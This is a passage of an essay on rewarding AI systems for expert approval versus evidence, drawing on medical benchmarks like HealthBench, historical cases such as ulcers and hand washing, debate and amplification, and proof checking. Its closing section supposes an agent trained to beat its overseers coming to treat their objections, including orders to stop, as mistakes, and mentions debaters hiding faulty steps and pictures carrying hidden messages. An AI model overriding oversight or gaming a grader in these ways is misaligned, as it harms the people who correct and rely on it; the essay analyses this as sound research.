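Scientists can also be too generous. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 from human experts and 24 from an AI system. After reviewers had rated the ideas on paper, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea without knowing where it came from. They spent an average of 103 hours on it and wrote a short paper, and a new group of experts reviewed the results. The scores are out of 10.

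| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the experiments and lower afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more on every measure, although the final human lead could be due to chance with so few projects. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. Afterwards they could see whether it did, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements they had overlooked.

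The scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases. AI ideas rated more exciting at first tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. An agent rewarded for the first scores would learn to propose ideas that sound promising, and a lab that ran only the top-rated ideas would miss some of the good ones. The study doesn't directly test how experts treat dissent, since a new prompting method doesn't contradict anyone's theory. The second scores are also expert opinion, though from experts who had seen results.

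A follow-up in 2026, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, replaced opinion with automated experiments that measured whether each idea improved a model's performance. Reinforcement learning on these measurements improved the average idea but not the best ones, because the model converged on safe, simple proposals. So a reward that favours reliable small gains over occasional large ones can make a model too cautious, even when no expert disapproves of bold ideas.

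### The case for community judgment

Tong and colleagues have a good argument for learning from the community anyway. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but it can't check whether a research idea is worth pursuing. Asking experts is expensive, and each expert has their own preferences. Citations already exist for millions of papers and reflect the decisions of many researchers over years. Tong and colleagues also appeal to the philosopher David Hume, who thought a standard of taste could come from the joint verdict of qualified judges.

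Citations have two advantages over a contemporary panel. Scientists usually cite finished work, so they have seen the results that Si and colleagues' first reviewers lacked. And people in any field can cite a paper. The gastroenterologists who turned Marshall down in 1983 could not have stopped microbiologists from citing him. Zhang and Evans found that surprising papers attract citations from more disciplines than other papers, so counting citations from every field could help dissenters in particular.

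The alternatives often depend on scientists' choices too. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) tests models by having them choose the next step in a research project, and counts the original researchers' choice as correct. In one case, reinforcement learning had led a system to propose only simple ideas. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change what the system was learning to maximise, while the researchers and another model chose to improve its ability to carry out complex ideas. Claude's answer was marked wrong, although both choices are sensible.

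The argument for citations is weaker if AI starts choosing them. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) tested eleven models from three organisations. Each trial offered a model 30 papers drawn at random from the same 120. The models ranked the papers almost identically, whatever the prompt, and repeatedly left some out despite dozens of chances to cite them. Human experts given the same choices showed no comparable pattern. If scientists let such models write their reference lists, the papers ranked lowest will lose citations across the literature, and the next AI judge trained on citation counts will learn to rank them even lower.

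## Medical AI graded by today's physicians

Physicians now write scoring guides, or rubrics, specifically to grade AI. The best-known collection is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, each ending in a question for the tested model to answer. According to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote most of the conversations, but 262 physicians wrote the rubrics. These contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

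Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something an answer shouldn't do, according to TechRound. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria the answer meets. The score is the answer's total divided by the highest possible total.

### How often physicians agreed

To check GPT-4.1's grading, OpenAI had physicians judge whether particular answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed these 60,896 judgments. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. OpenAI's own analysis put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, and GPT-4.1's agreement with them fell in the same range.

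Differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments. Most of the variation depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation left out information or was ambiguous, but practically unchanged when the medical question had no settled answer.

Split votes are therefore a poor guide to which medical questions are open, and an even poorer guide to errors that most physicians share. If 5% of gastroenterologists in 1983 had taken the bacterial theory of ulcers seriously, two chosen at random would both have rejected it about 90% of the time, and the records would have shown agreement.

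Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, show that this agreement reveals little about accuracy. They looked at 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two physicians each judged whether an answer was free of factual errors. All three agreed in 3,380 cases. If they were right in all of those, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66.2% to 100%, depending on how often it was right in the remaining cases. If they were sometimes wrong when they agreed, its accuracy could be below 66.2%. HealthBench can't be used to determine the actual figure, because its only evidence is clinicians' opinions.

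### Outscoring physicians on their own criteria

OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It has 525 conversations started by medical professionals, with 1,135 criteria. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports that at least three physicians reviewed each example. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 outscored physicians who had unlimited time and web access.

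A model can do this without knowing anything that physicians as a group don't already accept. It only has to cover their criteria more completely than one physician does. In Zheng and colleagues' Chinese benchmark, physicians answered 285 of the cases and met only 34% of the criteria that other physicians had written.

Kaul and Khurshid found that about 86% of HealthBench Professional's criteria on clinical facts or decisions could be traced to a guideline or similar document. Physicians follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Some who depart from them are out of date, but others may have good reasons. One study found that physicians may follow guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives. So the rubrics seem to reflect the profession's official position more closely than its members' decisions.

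Other critics want a tighter link to guidelines. *GAPS* (2025) objects that the original HealthBench doesn't formally connect its criteria to the medical evidence. *GAPS* generates its rubrics automatically from guidelines. This would make grading more consistent, but a mistake in a guideline would enter every rubric built from it.

### From grading to training

A rubric becomes a reward once a developer trains a model to score well on it. More public information exists about grading with rubrics than about this kind of training. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on 52,209 decisions by physicians about whether answers met criteria. One would build a reward model the same way, but they use theirs to grade other models.

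A benchmark can also shape models indirectly, because developers compare versions by score. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports OpenAI's hope that benchmarks will give developers "incentives to continuously improve performance".

Kaul and Khurshid also surveyed the data used to train medical models since 2023. Most of the language models were trained on publications, guidelines and examination questions. Only some small models built from health records were trained on treatments paired with patient outcomes. Of 789 studies that tested language models on treatment decisions, 702 used guidelines or human opinion, rather than patient outcomes, as the correct answer.

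### A rubric from 1983

Suppose gastroenterologists in 1983 had written a HealthBench-style rubric for a patient whose duodenal ulcer keeps coming back. The invented rubric below scores three answers. The conventional answer recommends an acid-reducing drug and less stress. The second answer follows Marshall and Warren's data and recommends antibiotics along with the drug. The cautious answer recommends the drug, says the cause is uncertain, and suggests joining a trial of antibiotics.

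| Criterion | Points | Conventional | Antibiotics now | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends an acid-reducing drug | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Advises reducing stress | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends antibiotics | −7 | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| Total | | 17 | 6 | 13 |
| Score out of 17 | | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.76 |

The penalty was reasonable while antibiotics were unproven, but the rubric should not rank the conventional answer above the one that proposes a trial.

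Now add a criterion worth 6 points for stating the uncertainty and proposing a trial. The highest possible total rises to 23. The conventional answer falls to 0.74, the premature one to 0.26, and the trial answer rises to 0.83. An agent trained on this rubric would learn to propose the trial. (It would also learn to add the advice on stress, which would bring its score to 1.00.)

The result depends heavily on the wording and the points. The trial answer beats the conventional one only if the new criterion is worth more than 4 points. If the grader counts proposing a trial of antibiotics as recommending them, the trial answer loses 7 points and scores 0.52. The new criterion would then have to be worth more than 11 points, above HealthBench's limit of 10.

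Somebody would also have to think of the criterion. Zheng and colleagues gave their physicians 73 general criteria. One rewards cautious language where there is "genuine uncertainty", and another rewards steering users away from pseudoscience and "extreme therapies". A gastroenterologist who was sure that acid caused ulcers would have seen no uncertainty to mention, and might have used the second criterion to reward steering users away from antibiotics.

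### When the answer key goes out of date

By 1994 the recommended treatment for infected patients was an acid-reducing drug plus antibiotics, but this combination would still score 0.35 on the 1983 rubric.

Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, trained a small model on current cancer guidelines and tested it on an older benchmark called MedGUIDE. The model's score rose from 63.1% to 82.1% on liver cancer, where the guideline hadn't changed, but fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on lung cancer, where the answer key was largely outdated. On a newer test of lung cancer staging, the same training raised its score from 44.8% to 58.4%. A developer who looked only at MedGUIDE's lung cancer questions would have concluded that the training had done harm.

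However, GPT-5.4 scored 82.1% on those questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1%. Either these strong models still give the old recommendations, or the answer key is less outdated than Huang and colleagues think.

Models can go out of date too. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected reviews of medical evidence by Cochrane, which updates many of its reviews as new studies appear. They found 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, and it had changed its conclusion on 512 of them. For example, in 2011 it found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but in 2019 it concluded that they may help a little.

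The researchers asked eight models to say whether the evidence supported each claim, refuted it or was insufficient. The models gave the outdated answer 32% to 41% of the time, not much more than the 33% expected from picking one of the three answers at random. Many of the changes were also from "insufficient" to a firm answer, so they didn't overturn a consensus.

The researchers' full set of 16,501 questions provides better evidence of lag. The models' average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. OLMo 2, one of the eight models, has public training data, and older reviews appear in it more often than newer ones because websites and later papers have had longer to repeat them.

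### Recognising a revision and applying it

A model can fail to update a medical recommendation even when it is given the new guideline. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built a test called ChronoEvo from 1,709 revisions to clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, and asked for an updated recommendation. Another model, GPT-5, judged the results.

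| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully applied the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers. It more often failed by leaving something out, such as a condition on who should get the treatment, or by getting the strength of the recommendation wrong. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of its answers, chosen to include many weak ones. Of the 144 that applied a revision incompletely, they judged 61 clinically incorrect.

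The revisions most like the ulcer case replace one recommendation with another. Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of these but fully applied only 41.1%, the lowest rate of any type, although the differences among types, taken together, could be due to chance. Telling the model to put the new evidence first reduced outdated content to 4.3% but hardly changed how often it fully applied a revision.

### Lagging behind experts and following them into error

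If an agent tells a patient in 1996 that bacteria don't cause ulcers, the error is lag, because the NIH panel has already accepted the bacterial cause. The same answer in 1984 is deference, because the agent is repeating what most gastroenterologists believe. The two errors need different fixes, even though the patient hears the same thing.

Developers can reduce lag by giving the agent newer guidelines or collecting fresh ratings. Neither would have helped in 1984, because the newest guidelines and ratings would have contained the same mistake. ChronoEvo treats the current guideline as correct, so an agent that repeated the 1984 consensus perfectly would have earned full marks.

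Some remedies for lag could make deference worse, because they teach a model to put an official document above other evidence. Kaul and Khurshid give the example of ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. A published case report describes a woman with a variant in the cystic fibrosis gene whose repeated attacks of pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas) stopped after she took it. Her condition was not one of the drug's approved uses.

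Kaul and Khurshid wrote a multiple-choice question about her and asked Google's Gemini to check the answers against the drug's official label. Gemini accepted "ineffective" as correct, but changed its answer to "effective, with low certainty" when they attached the case report. It also correctly rejected the drug for an invented patient whose pancreatitis came from alcohol. So Gemini could weigh the report sensibly, but the instruction to rely on the label had kept it from considering such evidence. This is only one example, and a single recovery is weak evidence that a drug works.

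### Scoring against a diagnosis

Microsoft used a different standard in a study published in *Science* in October 2026, scoring an AI system called MAI-DxO on whether its diagnoses matched the expected ones. The study used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where the expected diagnosis was the one published in the journal, and a set of more typical emergency cases. The system started with a short description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before committing to a diagnosis.

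MAI-DxO was right on 83% of the difficult cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians were right on 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. The system scored 80% on the emergency cases, and physicians scored 47%. The study didn't include teams of specialists, who might have done better, and simulated cases can't show whether patients would have recovered.

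This kind of scoring can reward an agent for being right when physicians are wrong. The system solved 83% of the difficult cases, compared with 36% for the average physician in the study, so in at least 47% of the cases it succeeded where an average physician gave a wrong answer or none.

 If those physicians had graded its diagnoses by comparing them with their own, it would have lost marks for its successes.

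But the published diagnosis still uses the disease categories of its time. In the 2025 version of *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues), another model scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and only a 4 or 5 counted as correct. A diagnosis with the right general disease but a major error about its cause got a 3. If the test had been run in 1983, "duodenal ulcer caused by a bacterial infection" would probably have got a 3 and counted as wrong.

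The agent could not have proved its point by ordering a test, either. When it asks for a test that the published case doesn't mention, the simulation generates a result consistent with the rest of the case. If an agent had asked for a silver stain of the stomach lining, a simulation built on the medicine of 1983 would probably have reported no bacteria. The evaluation rewards good inquiry only within what the physicians who wrote the case already understood.

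### The case for physician grading

Most patients who ask an AI system for advice need what a good physician would tell them today. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health questions. Suppose each asks one question a day, and the model departs from accepted practice in 1% of its answers. If one in five of those departures is right, 80,000 people get better advice every day and 320,000 get worse advice. Physicians' criteria would catch most of the 320,000. Prasad and colleagues found that some medical practices fail trials, but that doesn't show which of today's practices will fail next.

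Physicians can also grade things that no trial measures, such as whether an answer is kind, clear and suitably urgent. Ethan Goh, who directs a Stanford group that evaluates medical AI, told Fierce Healthcare that HealthBench was a step in the right direction. He pointed out that models were already scoring close to 100% on the multiple-choice exams used before it.

Kaul and Khurshid accept that people should judge qualities like empathy, and they acknowledge the view that any medical AI in use must conform to guidelines and clinical consensus. But they argue that AI should help resolve medical controversies as well as repeat the current position, and eventually help write the guidelines. To make that possible, they want developers to train models on what happened to patients after treatment, though they concede that most databases of medical records aren't ready for large-scale training.

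## Rewarding evidence, later verdicts and checked results

Kaul and Khurshid propose training medical models on patient outcomes, which would reward a model for being right rather than for agreeing with physicians. Developers could do the same in other fields by scoring an agent against what experts later conclude.

### Waiting for the later verdict

Suppose an agent has to state a probability $q$ that a dissenter is right. Once the dispute is over, the developers subtract a penalty of $(1-q)^2$ if the dissenter was right and $q^2$ if not. An agent that privately puts the probability at $p$ expects a penalty of

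$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$$

which is smallest when $q=p$. If the agent believes 70%, it expects to lose 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.30 by claiming certainty, and 0.63 by saying 5% to please a panel. So honesty pays, whereas under approval training the agent's belief made no difference to its reward.

The trouble is the wait. The last column of the table assumes that a training run takes three months.

| Case | Claim | Later verdict | Delay | Training runs in that time |
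|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand washing | 1847 | 1880s | At least 33 years | At least 132 |
| Continental drift | 1912 | About 1967 | 55 years | 220 |
| Ulcers | 1984 | 1994 | 10 years | 40 |

Even in the fastest case, developers would have replaced the model many times before they could score its answer.

Developers could train an agent on disputes that have already ended. They could start with Cochrane's 512 changed conclusions, but the set would also need many dissenters who were wrong, such as Duesberg, or the agent would learn that dissenters are usually right. But a model whose training data includes the outcome can earn full reward by recalling it, and the models trained without it are still weak. It's also unclear whether training on old disputes would make an agent better at judging new ones.

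A quicker option is to score predictions of the next measurement. At the end of 1847, a doctor who thought hand washing had lowered the First Clinic's death rate would have expected it to stay near 3%, while one who thought an epidemic had merely passed would have expected it to climb back towards 10%. The rate for 1848 was 1.3%, so scoring predictions against the clinic's records would have rewarded belief in hand washing within a year.

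This would have worked less well in the other two cases. Ulcers come back within a year or so if the bacteria survive, but there was no result to predict until somebody ran a trial. Continents move too slowly for any instrument of the 1920s to have detected the movement.

An agent can also delay its own correction. If it advises against a trial and people follow the advice, the evidence that would have lowered its score never appears. The Greek authorities refused Lykoudis's trial in 1967, so an agent that had called his treatment worthless would have received no penalty for it that year or for a long time afterwards.

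### Approving the test instead of the answer

Experts can rate a proposed experiment the day they read it, without believing the theory behind it. David Forman thought Marshall's claims were worth disproving, and the Vienna faculty voted for Skoda's commission when most obstetricians rejected Semmelweis.

However, a panel that simply picks its favourite experiment may never pick the important one. In 1954 it would probably have preferred another study of vagotomy to a silver stain of Palmer's samples. A better reward would come from asking the experts what each theory predicts. These numbers are invented:

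| Experiment in 1954 | Possible result | Chance if bacteria live in the stomach | Chance if they don't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver stain of Palmer's samples | Spiral bacteria appear | 95% | 2% | 93 points |
| Another vagotomy study | Most ulcers heal | 80% | 82% | 2 points |

A gastroenterologist who rejected the bacterial theory could still have filled in both columns. The vagotomy study scores badly because reducing acid helps whether or not there are bacteria, so its result doesn't help decide between the theories.

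The difference shouldn't be the whole reward, since a ridiculous theory can also make a sharp prediction. Developers would also have to consider the cost of the test and how likely the theory is, so the panel's disbelief would again affect the reward. The silver stain would still be rewarded because it was so cheap. A survey of the Atlantic floor in 1926 probably would not, and nobody could have proposed looking for magnetic stripes then. Wegener's suggestion to re-examine the supposed ice-age deposits in North America was affordable, and his opponents expected the result to go against him, but a favourable result would only have removed an objection to drift.

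Approving tests also doesn't help a patient who needs a prescription today. A demand for more research can be dangerous, as suspending HIV testing in South Africa would have been. Raters would have to consider what happens to people while the study runs.

### Amplification and debate

Christiano's approval-directed agent was meant to follow the judgment its overseer would reach after long thought. Amplification is his method for better approximating that judgment. The overseer splits a hard question into easier ones, has copies of the agent answer them, and combines the answers. The agent then trains on the combined answer and, once improved, helps with the next round.

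In Semmelweis's case, the smaller questions might have been whether luck could explain the fall in deaths, whether the Second Clinic's death rate had fallen as much, and what else had changed in May 1847. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei used the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) to train models on small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. A scientific dispute may not break into parts as cleanly as those problems do, especially if the field's concepts suggest the wrong questions.

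Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a related idea, debate, in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs argue for different answers, a judge picks the winner, and the winner gets the reward. The hope is that exposing a falsehood is easier than defending one.

Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). AIs debated the answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read, and could support their arguments with verified quotations. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. But in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues found that debate's advantage over letting the judge answer alone was much less consistent when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

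In debate, a dishonest debater can build an argument so long that its opponent can't find the faulty step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a way round this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), but their guarantee depends on assumptions about how stable the arguments are.

The ulcer case in 1954 looks a lot like Khan and colleagues' experiment. One debater could have quoted Freedberg and Barron on silver stains, and the judge could have looked up the passage. In Vienna, a debater could have told anyone who blamed an epidemic that the First Clinic's death rate had stayed high after it moved into the other clinic's wards. Both points would have made the experts' position harder to defend, though neither would have settled the dispute.

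Continental drift in 1926 is different, because no document contained the data needed to settle it. A good debate would have discredited the forces Wegener proposed and his Greenland measurements, and also the idea that continent-sized land bridges could sink into the ocean floor. The judge would then have put the probability of drift between 20% and 80%, as a fair reader already did. More time would not have helped much either. The debate would still have been better than a panel that rewarded confident rejection.

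Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a further problem that can defeat even an overseer who is smarter than the agent. Suppose the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and gives the overseer only part of its solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but will probably find a different solution and can't tell whether the agent's part is correct. The agent can easily fix this by showing the rest of the grid. The problem is harder to fix when the agent must produce a picture with no hidden message. Finding a message proves that the picture fails, but there is no short proof that it passes.

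Semmelweis was mostly in the second position. He could publish his tables, but he had no short proof that nothing else had lowered the death rate, so critics could always suggest another cause.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, an author can write a proof as code in Lean, a proof assistant, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. People still have to check that the code states the intended theorem. A developer can then give a reward of 1 for a proof that passes and 0 for one that doesn't, regardless of how many mathematicians like the result.

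On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 mathematical problems, all by an unreleased model. It withdrew three within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code that a computer can check. That leaves almost 400 for people to check by reading.

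One of the manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a colouring puzzle in which each rule connects two points, and the colour of either point determines the colour of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy, because you can try each colour for one point and follow the rules from there. Khot conjectured that when a few rules may fail and there are enough colours, it is NP-hard even to tell a puzzle in which nearly all the rules can hold from one in which hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. It follows that for many practical optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard too.

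The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the day after the release that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had understood it yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years and never doubted it, though many of her colleagues did. She called the paper "horribly written" and the construction at its centre "alien craziness". So a panel of specialists who graded the paper by reading it might well have given it a bad mark, even if they all believed the conjecture. Lean accepted it anyway. (This doesn't tell us how OpenAI trained the model. It only shows that Lean could have supplied the reward.)

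### A result that specialists didn't expect

The best example of an AI result that went against expert opinion concerns matrix multiplication, a basic operation on square tables of numbers. The usual method takes about $n^3$ steps for two tables with $n$ rows. Volker Strassen found a faster method in the late 1960s, and researchers have since tried to find the lowest possible exponent, called $\omega$. For tables with 10,000 rows, an exponent of 3 means about a trillion steps and an exponent of 2 about 100 million, ignoring constant factors.

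OpenAI's October manuscripts included a method with an exponent of 9/4, which takes about a billion steps for the same tables. On 24 November the company published a proof that no method can do better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues had often expressed "extreme confidence" that the true exponent was 2.

This is Aaronson's memory rather than a survey, and he had just been vindicated in doubting his colleagues' view. His other example is more convincing in that respect because he had expected the wrong answer. In 2007 he and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on its quantum bits, given access to the right source of yes-or-no answers. OpenAI's model proved that it could, which Aaronson calls "the opposite of what most of us expected".

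Suppose that 90% of specialists would have preferred 2 to 9/4 as the exponent of matrix multiplication. If the starting model was evenly split between the two answers and $\beta=0.1$, an agent trained on the specialists' approval would have answered 9/4 about once in 3.5 billion times. A proof checker's result doesn't depend on whether a claim agrees with the consensus. The October release also confirmed beliefs that hardly anyone had questioned, including L = BPL, which says that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

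### Fields without a checker

No program could have checked whether hands carried childbed fever the way Lean checks a proof. The closest equivalent in medicine or geology is a measurement, and some of the measurements in these cases were badly wrong. If developers in 1954 had rewarded an agent for matching Palmer's 1,180 samples, it would have learned to say that the stomach contains no bacteria. The results would have seemed objective until somebody compared Palmer's stain with a better one. Rewarding an agent in 1932 for matching Jelstrup's longitudes would have taught it to say that Greenland moves 10 metres a year.

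Randomised trials are much better, and the Austrian trial of antibiotics for ulcers would have been an excellent source of reward. But it appeared nine years after Marshall and Warren's paper in *The Lancet*, and it needed patients, money and researchers who thought it was worth doing. Lean can check thousands of attempts at a proof without any of these.

Even where a checker exists, it may reward the wrong thing. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, including Terence Tao, criticised AI companies in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* for using famous problems as benchmarks. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

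Moshkovitz's experience with the Unique Games paper supports them. Aaronson also expects that people may need years to understand the new proofs. Understanding has practical value too. In Vienna, doctors who knew why handwashing worked had more reason to do it thoroughly.

This argument is a good reason not to reward proofs alone, but it only weakly supports going back to approval, because experts can feel they understand something and be wrong, as many gastroenterologists were about ulcers in 1980. Developers could instead reward a proof only if the checker accepts it, and then have mathematicians rate how much they learned from it. A clear explanation of something false would get no reward. In medicine, expert ratings are easy to collect but there is often no equivalent of the checker, which is the situation that approval training started from.

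### Telling models when to disagree

Developers can also write down how a model should treat expert opinion and train it to follow the document, as Anthropic does for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude should "disagree with experts when it has good reason to", and that its confidence should follow the evidence even where official scientific or government bodies take another position. It also rejects deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy, calling them "epistemic cowardice". This would rule out saying only that the evidence is mixed when the model believes a dissenter is probably right.

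OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty in the Spec as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" will fail when people most need its abilities. The passage also warns against a model "substituting its own judgment" for people's, but it is about working out what users want, not whether experts are right.

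Care, another of the five values, includes following relevant professional norms. An agent advising an ulcer patient in 1983 could have followed both values by recommending the standard drug and explaining why it might not be enough. But if its raters cared more about the norm than the explanation, it would soon have learned to leave the explanation out.

The phrase "good reason" has a similar problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as one. Levy thought he had good reason to dismiss Semmelweis's figures. If he had been grading the agent under Anthropic's document, he could have marked it down for disagreeing with experts without a good reason while following the instructions as he understood them. Written guidance would have helped an agent that already believed Semmelweis, provided that the graders rewarded candour for its own sake, but not one that had misjudged the evidence.

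Examples may teach a model more than the general rule does, but they have to be difficult. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have answers that are too obvious, so they don't show a model what to do in hard cases. A useful example of disagreement with experts would show the model Marshall and Warren's results for their 100 patients, rather than a flat-Earther's claims, and reward an answer that takes the finding seriously without claiming that it proves the cause.

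### Dissent in speech, deference in action

Rewarding any of this raises a serious safety concern. Christiano's agent accepts correction because its overseer would approve of its doing so. An agent that has earned rewards by being right when its overseers were wrong may come to treat their objections, including an order to stop, as mistakes. Such an agent would be especially dangerous if it were as confident and as wrong as Duesberg.

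The usual reply is that the agent can say it disagrees and still leave the decision to people. Suppose it disagrees with its overseers about 100 decisions and is right about 34 of them, the same rate as the challenger in the earlier example. If it always acts on its own judgment, it improves 34 decisions and makes 66 worse. If it only states its view and people then run a test that supports a right challenge 90% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time, they change their minds correctly in about 31 cases and wrongly in about 3.

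So leaving the decision to people loses three good changes and avoids 63 bad ones, but only if people run the test. If they ignore the agent, nothing gets better or worse.

Both companies have adopted some version of this reply. Askell and colleagues write that Claude can comply with a request while honestly expressing disagreement, and that it should not undermine appropriate human oversight even when it is confident in its reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec requires models to support correction and shutdown, and to flag any disagreement with people's decisions. OpenAI had said in March 2026 that benefiting humanity was the company's goal, not one it wanted its models "to pursue autonomously". In its October announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI asks models to use good judgment in cases their instructions don't cover, but still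 within human oversight.

This arrangement would probably have worked fairly well in Vienna. An agent could have told Klein that the washing was likely to save lives, and Klein did consent to it. It would have worked much worse in South Africa, where leading HIV researchers had already told Mbeki's government what an honest agent would have said. If the agent then deferred, the drugs would still not have reached the patients, and just as many people would have died.

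That is a terrible harm, but an agent allowed to overrule governments on AIDS could also have been convinced by Duesberg. Nobody has a reliable way to give that permission only to agents that are right. The case for deference is strongest while people can't check in advance which agents those are, and it should weaken if they learn how.

The line between speech and action is also less clear than the reply assumes. If a chatbot tells millions of patients that their doctors are probably wrong, some will stop taking their medicine, and no doctor or regulator will have made that decision. Askell and colleagues are aware of this, and want Claude to be wary of promoting its own views because it talks to so many people. An agent in 1984 could have told researchers plainly that Marshall might be right and that they should run a trial. It should have told patients the same thing about the evidence,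 but also that nobody yet knew which antibiotics worked and that stopping the acid-reducing drug could be dangerous.

Finally, this arrangement needs a reward that doesn't discourage dissent. If the same raters score both what the agent says and what it does, they will reward its obedience but may also train it to stop disagreeing. Developers could use people's approval to score the agent's actions and score its stated probabilities separately, on questions where a proof, a measurement or a trial supplies the answer. The agent would then have to extend this honesty to questions that nobody can check yet. If it doesn't, and approval determines what it says about those questions, training will still remove the dissent.
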